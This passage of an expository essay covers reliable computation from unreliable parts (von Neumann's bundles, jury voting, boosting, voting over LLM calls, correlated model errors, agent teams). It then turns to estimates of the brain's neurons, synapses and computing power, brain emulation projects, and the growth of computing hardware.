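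His second remedy needed far fewer components. He replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires carrying the same signal. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and as 0 if at most 7 per cent are, and anything in between is a malfunction. He replaced each NAND gate with N NAND gates in parallel, each taking one wire from each of the two incoming bundles.

This step makes errors more common, even if the gates work perfectly. Suppose both bundles should be fully on, but 5 per cent of the wires in each are off. A NAND gate correctly outputs 0 only if both of its input wires are on, so about 9.75 per cent of the output wires come on when they shouldn't, which already exceeds the 7 per cent limit. Von Neumann therefore added a restoring stage, which splits each wire in two, shuffles the wires, pairs them up in a new rank of NAND gates, and then repeats these steps once.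 If a fraction α of the wires was on before the restoring stage, about 2α² − α⁴ are on after it. The 9.75 per cent drops to 1.9 per cent, while a bundle with 95 per cent of its wires on rises to 99 per cent. Any level below 61.8 per cent moves towards 0, and any level above it moves towards 100 per cent.

Once the gates' own failures are included, the scheme works only if ε, the chance that a gate fails, is below 1.07 per cent. The table gives the chance that one bundled operation malfunctions when ε is 0.5 per cent. Its values come from a 2010 edition, whose editor recalculated them. Von Neumann's were somewhat lower.

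| Wires in each bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 in 10^19 |

Reliability improves steeply with bundle size. Doubling a bundle from 10,000 to 20,000 wires makes a malfunction about 300 million times rarer. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. For the brain, he assumed 10^13 parts, each active ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years. That required bundles of 23,000 to 28,000 wires, so by his reckoning the brain's 10^13 parts would be equivalent to only about 400 million perfect ones. He thought the method impractical with vacuum tubes but not necessarily unreasonable for parts as small as the brain's.

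He was cautious about whether brains do this. Nerves are bundles of fibres, and he thought some pools of neurons might restore signals. But it also seemed to him that nerve signals carry quantities by the frequency of their pulses, and that the brain uses much shorter chains of steps than a computer would for similar problems.

In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch says von Neumann "was unhappy with his findings". To get acceptable reliability, von Neumann had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain, and far too many of them. McCulloch's recollection, from about ten years later, is gloomier than the verdict in the lectures. McCulloch had reason to doubt that neurons were good enough, because when he asked neuroanatomists what share of nerve fibres go completely astray, they guessed between 2 and 10 per cent.

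For neurons with an error rate of one in 200, von Neumann's scheme needed 5,000 neurons to compute and two more ranks of 5,000 to restore the signal in order to reduce errors to one in a million operations. McCulloch, whom von Neumann had asked to work on the problem, thought it needed so many largely because each gate had only two inputs. His collaborator Leo Verbeek reduced the number to ten neurons per rank by connecting every neuron in a rank to every wire in the incoming bundles. Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd later improved on this by spreading each computation over many neurons in an error-correcting code, which required even more connections. Real neurons have many inputs, so the brain is better suited to these schemes than to von Neumann's.

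All of these designs rely on elaborate wiring. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, pointed out that von Neumann had assumed the wiring never fails, although a long wire is more likely to fail than a short one. Gács therefore studied a single row of identical cells, each connected only to its two neighbours. Letting each cell take a majority vote with its neighbours doesn't seem to work, because two adjacent wrong cells outnumber the one correct cell in each other's votes and so stay wrong. Gács proved that the row can still compute reliably if the cells form blocks, the blocks form larger blocks, and the cells keep repairing this organisation while they compute.

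This means that unreliable parts are, in principle, no obstacle to premise 2, as long as they fail rarely enough and usually not at the same time. The result matters little for digital computers, because modern gates almost never fail, but it matters more for larger components, such as programs that often give wrong answers.

### Voting and boosting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose that each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority vote among three of them is right 65 per cent of the time, among 11 about 75 per cent, and among 101 about 98 per cent. With enough voters, the majority is almost certain to be right, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters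 makes the majority less reliable, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

The theorem's result depends heavily on the voters judging independently. If all 101 voters repeat one newspaper's answer on 30 per cent of questions, and the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to about 87 per cent. Even a million voters could not raise it above 88 per cent.

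Boosting is a way to get round this problem when somebody can choose what the members learn. Computer scientists had asked whether a method that learns rules only slightly better than chance could always be turned into one that learns highly accurate rules. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it could. His construction trains three rules for sorting examples into two classes:

1. The first rule learns from ordinary examples.
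2. The second learns from a selection that the first gets right exactly half the time, so copying the first rule would be no better than guessing.
3. The third learns only from examples on which the first two disagree.

The three rules then vote. If each is wrong with probability η on the examples it was trained for, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³ on ordinary examples. This is von Neumann's formula for three independent copies, but Schapire didn't have to assume independence. He chose the training examples so that the second rule couldn't just repeat the first one's mistakes, and the third rule decides the vote whenever the first two disagree.

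A group of three can then serve as one member of a larger group of three. If each rule is wrong 40 per cent of the time, six levels of grouping use 729 rules and reduce the error to 0.24 per cent.

Boosting requires training examples with known answers, because it has to identify the ones that a rule got wrong. It also requires a learning method that beats chance on every selection of examples it receives, including one made up entirely of the hardest cases. If the method can't learn a rule that does better than guessing on those cases, boosting cannot improve any further.

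### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to keep a language model accurate over a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

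The system makes a fresh call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these tend to come from faulty reasoning.

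To see how much this helps, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that all wrong votes agree with each other, and that votes are independent. Voting stops when one side leads by k. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with j wrong votes and k + j right ones. Its probability is p^(k+j)(1 − p)^j. Now change every vote to the opposite. This gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j(1 − p)^(k+j). The first probability is always p^k/(1 − p)^k times the second, whatever j is. Since every winning sequence has exactly one such partner, the right answer wins with probability

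p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The puzzle is solved only if the right answer wins the vote on all 1,048,575 moves. If each vote is right 99 per cent of the time, taking a single vote per move has practically no chance of success, and neither does requiring a lead of two votes. With a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the whole puzzle is solved about 34 per cent of the time. With a lead of four, it is solved about 98.9 per cent of the time. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

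The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3, so each move took at least three calls. The model's error rate was well below 1 per cent, on the order of one in a thousand for answers of normal length. The run completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The errors were not perfectly independent, though. Without the filter for suspicious answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than would be expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

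Dividing the task into single moves was essential. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be completely right, so the system would rarely get two correct answers that agreed. Meyerson and colleagues supplied this division themselves, along with the strategy for solving the puzzle, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Their experiment is good evidence that voting can make an unreliable model reliable on small, well-defined steps, but much weaker evidence about problems where finding the steps is the hard part. They report promising early results with agents that divide up long multiplications themselves, but leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break down in this way.

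### When the members make the same mistakes

Voting worked on the Towers of Hanoi because the model was unlikely to repeat most of its errors. Voting cannot correct an error that the model makes most of the time. If the model has a 40 per cent chance of getting a step right, requiring a three-vote lead gives the right answer only 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking once.

An obvious remedy is to use different models, in the hope that they have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, the first from 71 models and the second from 349. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the first set and 42 per cent in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 and 13 per cent.

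Some of this agreement is expected, since exam writers try to make wrong answers tempting, and people would probably also agree more often than chance. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when different companies had built them on different designs. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but be less useful for catching each other's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

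*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Fifteen models answered questions on Colombian law, and their majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Fifteen independent voters who were each right only 70 per cent of the time would have produced a correct majority about 95 per cent of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Shared errors may not fully explain the majority's lower accuracy, since an equal vote also lets weak models outvote the best one.

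On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but counting votes often failed to pick out the right answer. A rule that correctly chose which model to trust on each question would have done far better than any single model, but it would require considerable knowledge of Colombian law.

### Teams of agents

Agents in a team can also divide the work, exchange messages and check each other, as people do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In the first kind, agents worked separately and the system joined their results. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a leader with some direct discussion between agents. Teams and single agents had the same tools and roughly the same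 total computation, so each team member had less to use.

The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst result for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, with a leader | 57% better than the single agent |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, debating as equals | 35% worse |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, debating as equals | 11% worse |
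| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, leader and discussion | 70% worse |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the single agent's score, so even the best team scored 39 per cent lower on Minecraft planning than one agent working alone.

The agents' activity records help explain this. Financial analysis splits naturally into parts, so agents can examine different kinds of information at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though both were already easy to see, and only the third agent did any necessary work. Messages between the agents also used computation that the single agent could devote to the task.

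Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is only a tendency, since their statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results. The model was better for choosing between kinds of team, and correctly identified the best arrangement in 87 per cent of cases not used to build it.

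In the paper's introduction, Kim and colleagues also report that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times. That figure is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The proportion of tasks that teams failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The separate agents did not vote, so their poor results don't count against the jury theorem. The total amount of computation was also fixed, so the experiment tested only the effect of dividing it among more agents. Adding computation along with agents might give better results.

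Adding agents without limit has drawbacks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), named after a classic book about why adding programmers can delay a project, measured how much text teams of agents processed while developing web applications. The amount per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, while the total kept growing. These measurements don't show that larger teams built worse software.

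### General ability spread over a group

A group might also have abilities that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as a system that can do any task humans can routinely do. They propose that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but individually lack general intelligence. Marvin Minsky similarly pictured a single mind as made up of mindless agents.

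Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to companies and financial markets. A company can act as one agent although it consists of many people. In a market, prices combine information scattered among the traders, so the market can do things that no single trader could. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that every agent in a patchwork could pass its own safety check while the group had abilities that no individual check would reveal.

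The comparison with companies supports part of the proposal, because a company can do things that none of its members can do alone, such as designing and building an airliner. But the people in a company already have general intelligence. They notice when no department is handling a task, and they can learn a job that nobody planned for. The example therefore doesn't show that a group can have general intelligence when none of its members does.

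In the Colombian test, at least one member of the group nearly always had the right answer, but the vote still did worse than the best member. So besides a wide range of skills, a patchwork needs some way to send each problem to the right agent, divide problems that no single agent can handle, and recognise a good answer. The financial teams managed some of this, although single agents could already do about a third of those tasks.

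Tomašev and colleagues say only that general intelligence *may* first appear in a group, so one group's failure would not refute them. The clearest refutation would be a single agent that reached general intelligence before any group did. The proposal would also look much less likely if groups of specialised agents, given plenty of computation, kept failing at unfamiliar tasks that need several of their skills at once.

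A group's success would not by itself show that its general ability came from combining agents, because that ability might belong mainly to the lead agent. One could test this by having the lead agent work alone, with the same tools and as much computation as the whole group used. If it did just as well, the group would add nothing essential. One could also replace the lead agent with a simple program that passes tasks along by fixed rules. If the group could then handle only the kinds of task those rules covered, the general ability probably came from the lead agent rather than from how the agents worked together.

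## How many parts a brain has and how much each one computes

Premise 3 is that people can build enough components, so it needs a figure for "enough". Researchers can count the brain's cells and estimate its connections fairly well. They disagree far more about how much computing it takes to do the work of each cell or connection.

### Counting neurons and synapses

Neurons are packed more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so counting them in a few thin slices and multiplying gives an unreliable total. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues avoided this problem by dissolving whole brains while keeping the cell nuclei intact. They stirred the liquid until it was uniform, counted the nuclei in small samples, and used a stain that sticks to the nuclei of neurons to distinguish them from other cells. The average was 86.1 billion neurons, give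 or take 8.1 billion, and about as many cells of other kinds. They had only four brains, all from men, so the average is not accurate to the decimal place, but an error of 10 or 20 per cent makes no difference to what follows.

Synapses are harder to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so only an electron microscope can show them, and they begin to decay soon after death. Researchers count them in tiny samples and multiply by the volume of tissue. According to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. The number varies widely between neurons. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of those are small cells with about four inputs each. A large neuron in the cortex, the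 brain's folded outer layer, has thousands.

### From synapses to operations

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. For his main estimate, he multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, the signals per second at each synapse, and the operations per signal.

A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, and some older estimates assumed that this was the average. But Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. He estimated an average of 0.16 times a second for the cortex. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, partly because researchers easily miss neurons that rarely fire. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second.

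In the simplest model of a synapse, an incoming signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. In a real synapse, the voltage change builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and some signals never get across. One earlier estimate allowed 40 operations per signal for the build-up and fading alone, so Carlsmith uses 100 as his upper figure.

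| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per signal | 1 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

The high total is 10,000 times the low one. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of ten, and uncertainty about firing rates for another ten. Better microscopes and electrodes could narrow both. The remaining factor of 100 comes from uncertainty about the number of operations per signal, which no instrument can measure directly because it depends on which details of a synapse matter to thinking.

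The calculation also assumes that a computer needs to update a synapse only when a signal arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update may take several operations.

This kind of estimate gives an amount of computation that would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares it to studying a steel bridge to work out how many bricks would do the same job. The answer might be 100,000 bricks, but a better design might need far fewer.

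### Why the published estimates differ so much

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina rather than by counting synapses. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers already had programs that did a similar job. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about edges or motion in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to compute one such signal, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

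In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recounts that he had earlier scaled up the same billion by number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10^13. The choice of scaling method therefore changes the answer tenfold. The robot programs also may not have done everything a retina does. Carlsmith notes that neural networks trained to imitate the retina's output cells suggest higher figures. The retina may also be a poor sample of the rest of the brain, because its signals flow mostly in one direction, while much of the brain is full of loops.

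*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is about copying a particular person's brain. It distinguishes a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also mimics the internal processes that cause them. This is close to the difference between weak and strong equivalence. The computing power an emulation needs depends on how detailed the copy must be, so Sandberg and Bostrom gave a separate estimate for each level of detail. The table combines Carlsmith's account of their figures with those listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

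| Estimate | What the computer has to reproduce | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled by neurons | Edge and motion detection | 10^13 |
| Moravec, scaled by size | Edge and motion detection | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith | Signals between neurons, and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | A network of neurons that send pulses | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10^22 |
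| Sandberg and Bostrom | The cells' chemistry as well | 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These estimates differ by up to 30 powers of ten, mostly because they include different amounts of detail. They differ little on the brain's anatomy. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a program imitating an old computer has to reproduce what is in the computer's memory and how that changes, but not the electronics of its circuits. Nobody knows how much of a brain's detail can be left out in the same way. When Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most placed the necessary level between 10^18 and 10^25, though people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

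Physics suggests that the highest figures measure the work of simulating a brain in molecular detail rather than the brain's own computing. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 10^22 bits a second. A digital computer might well need 10^43 operations a second to follow every molecule in a brain, but it would also need an enormous number to follow every molecule in a cup of tea. Carlsmith finds the energy argument fairly persuasive, though not conclusive. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match human performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

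### Is a neuron a simple component?

A single threshold unit like those of McCulloch and Pitts cannot compute XOR. But a real neuron has dendrites, the branches that hold most of its synapses, and these process signals as well as carrying them to the cell body.

Albert Gidon and colleagues reported an example in 2020. They recorded from dendrites in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. Some dendrites produced an electrical pulse that was strongest when the input was just large enough to trigger it and weakened as the input grew. Gidon's team then built a computer model of a neuron with such dendrites and gave it two groups of inputs. Either group alone triggered the pulse, but both together suppressed it, which is XOR. The team showed XOR only in the model, so it is still unknown whether neurons in a living brain use this ability.

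The ability to compute XOR hardly affects the count by itself, because four NAND gates can do it. In general, branches may not add much. Carlsmith gives the example of an artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs, which needs 1,000 additions and about 10 more operations to turn the sum into an output. If the inputs are instead split evenly among ten branches, each branch adds up its 100 inputs and applies its own simple function, and the cell body combines the ten results. The total rises from 1,010 operations to 1,120. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would rise only about elevenfold. The increase could be much larger if the computer had to update every branch each millisecond, whether or not a signal had arrived.

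The best evidence for a much higher count is *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They fed random signals to the synapses of a very detailed computer simulation of a large rat cortical neuron, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and pulses millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with five to eight layers. The version that Carlsmith examined, from a 2020 preprint, had seven layers with 128 channels each. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let nearby inputs strengthen one another's effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single layer of 128 units between input and output could imitate it.

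Carlsmith estimates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A simple model neuron that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold takes about 10^4. Modeling every neuron with a seven-layer network would bring the brain's total to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times his upper figure.

Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, partly because a smaller network might do the same job. In 2024, Aaron Spieler and colleagues presented one that matched the same simulated neuron using fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters and a slowly fading memory of past inputs. If the model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, it needs around 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s, and 10^11 copies would need 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This is still twenty times the top of Carlsmith's range, but a thousand times less than the seven-layer networks would need. The result also shows that a network found to do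 a task can be much larger than the task requires.

Later work from Segev and London's group suggests that an estimate based on a rat neuron may be too low for people. In a study released at the end of 2024, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues used trained networks to compare detailed models of rat and human neurons. The human ones were harder to imitate, mainly because of their larger and differently branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors.

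The difficulty of predicting a neuron's behaviour is also an imperfect measure of how much useful computing it does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but couldn't be used to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a better test, training a real neuron on a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If one cell could learn that, it would be strong evidence that simple models of neurons leave out a great deal.

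The complexity of real neurons is a problem for anyone who equates one artificial neuron with one real neuron. Comparisons between the number of parameters in a language model and the number of synapses in a brain often make a similar mistake. Premise 2 does not require this equivalence, because it allows many simple components to stand in for one neuron, and Beniaguev's network consists entirely of simple components. If each neuron needs a thousand times more of them, premise 3 becomes harder to satisfy but premise 2 is unaffected. Refuting premise 2 would require finding a neuron whose contribution to cognition no practical number of components could match. The network experiments could not have found one, because the neuron that the networks imitated was already a computer program.

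### Copying a brain part by part

Copying a brain would avoid the difficulty in premise 4, because evolution has already found the arrangement. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete record of the brain's parts, and of the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough to copy it without understanding how the whole brain works. If they are right, it should already be possible to copy the smallest brains.

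The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Researchers traced its connections by hand from electron microscope pictures and published a nearly complete wiring diagram in 1986. OpenWorm, a collaborative project begun in 2011, has used the diagram to simulate the worm's neurons, muscles and body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that signals in this simulation go from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot react to anything it touches. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the tiny gates that control a cell's electrical activity, so the simulation uses figures from other animals for the rest. The simulated worm can crawl, but it does not yet follow scents, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do.

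BAAIWorm, released in 2024, does include feedback from the body and its surroundings. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail, along with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. The developers checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from only five real ones. They then adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's overall activity resembled recordings from living worms. The model omits more than half the neurons, as well as neuropeptides, which are signalling chemicals that can spread beyond a single synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

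This slow progress is mainly due to a shortage of data. Computing power cannot explain it, since an ordinary home computer can run a worm simulation. A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram would predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. Two worms of the same age can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections and still behave much alike, which may make weak equivalence easier to achieve.

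A model of the fruit fly's brain has worked better, with simpler components. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule of adding up its inputs and firing at a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical each neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits others. When the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons take part in feeding, and experiments on real flies largely agreed. It did similarly well for a circuit that makes flies clean their antennae.

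This is some of the best evidence that a neuron's place in the network can matter more than its internal details. But it concerns short paths from a sense to a movement, where one would expect wiring to matter most. The model cannot learn, leaves out neuropeptides and direct electrical connections between cells, and has no activity until someone stimulates it. It also has no body, so it predicts which neurons would start a movement but does not simulate the movement itself.

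Researchers have not yet mapped the complete wiring of any mammal's brain. The largest piece of mouse brain they have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. They have scanned a similar volume of human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, and have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of a finished map at about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's.

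Brain simulations have grown much faster than maps of the brain's connections. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and took roughly half a minute to simulate one second. The team modelled the neurons fairly realistically, with several compartments each. But nobody has mapped the connections of a whole mouse cortex, so the team filled in most of them using statistics about which types of cell connect to which. The simulation left out the rest of the brain, the body and learning, and it produced patterns of electrical activity but no behaviour.

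Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with simpler neurons would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one modern AI chip can provide. But the simulation would also need one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest such chip they mention has 0.288 terabytes. FLOP/s estimates leave out memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data, which Zanichelli and colleagues conclude are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

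Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, or nearly as many. *Why build a virtual brain?* (Colombo, 2016) describes one from 2012 with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, wired to imitate known connections in the macaque brain. That is about 250 synapses per neuron, well below the human average. Colombo argues that such simulations teach researchers more about their computers than about thinking. Also in 2012, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues presented Spaun, a model with only 2.5 million neurons, in circuits they had designed for particular jobs. Unlike the larger simulation, which had 26,000 times as many neurons, Spaun could recognise handwritten digits, remember a list, answer simple questions about it and write the answers with a simulated arm.

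## The growth of computing hardware since the 1940s

Carlsmith's main estimate of the brain's computation, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives premise 3 a rough target. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, did 5,000 additions a second in 1946. A machine had to be two billion times faster to reach even the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Power | Cost |
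|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC (vacuum tubes), 1946 | 5,000 | 20 ten-digit numbers | 150 kW | about $500,000 |
| IBM 7090 (transistors), 1959 | 229,000 | 150 kilobytes | unknown | about $3 million |
| Intel 4004 (microprocessor), 1971 | up to 92,000 | 640 bytes | about 1 W | $60 |
| ASCI Red (supercomputer), 1997 | 10^12 | 1 terabyte | 850 kW | about $50 million |
| Nvidia H100 (AI chip), 2022 | 10^15 | 80 gigabytes | 0.7 kW | about $30,000 |
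| Colossus (data centre), 2025 | 2 × 10^20 | about 19 petabytes | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Most of the figures for Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The memory figure is an estimate based on the chips Colossus probably contains.

The machines in the table perform different kinds of operations, so only large differences between rows mean much. ENIAC added ten-digit numbers, the Intel 4004 handled four binary digits at a time, and the AI chips' speeds are for operations on 16-bit numbers. The 4004 was slower than the IBM 7090 of twelve years earlier, but it was a single chip and cost about 50,000 times less. That price did not include memory or the other parts a working computer needs.

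### Nordhaus's long series

The longest record of this growth is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which places 253 devices on a single scale. A score of 1 is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He used addition time for the oldest devices, formulas that also accounted for memory and the length of the numbers for early computers, and standard test programs for later ones. Because small errors could build up across the linked tests, a colleague checked the result by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary PC. The PC was 470 billion times faster than hand calculation in this check, compared with 410 billion times on the linked scale.

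Nordhaus found that computing speed grew about two trillion times between 1850 and 2006, while the cost of a calculation, measured in hours of work, fell by a factor of 73 trillion. Almost all of both changes happened after about 1944. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times faster than hand calculation. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator at addition. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of a calculation halved about every 22 months, and after 1980 about every 13 months.

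Nordhaus warns that his figures from before 1945 may contain large errors, with some estimates differing by a factor of three. Errors of that size hardly matter next to a change by a factor of two trillion. On his scale, where a person scores 1, mechanical calculators had overtaken people by the late nineteenth century, which shows how little speed at arithmetic reveals about thinking.

### Smaller transistors

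A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a logic gate consists of a few transistors. Manufacturers print transistors on silicon photographically, so a finer pattern fits more of them into the same area. Gordon Moore, in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), predicted that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he got this figure by drawing a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and assuming the number would keep doubling every year. Each point was the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, so "Moore's law" was about cost from the start.

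In 1975 Moore revised his predicted doubling time for the number of components on a chip to two years, according to the Computer History Museum, although many writers, including Nordhaus, give it as 18 months. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every two years for decades. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* lists 2,300 transistors for Intel's 1971 chip and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000.

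Smaller transistors could also switch faster without overheating the chip. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by a given amount), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Halving a transistor's dimensions and its voltage halves C, cuts V² to a quarter and allows f to double. The transistor's power therefore falls to ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter. Four of these transistors fit where one did before, so the new chip has four times as many transistors, runs twice as fast and gives off no more heat.

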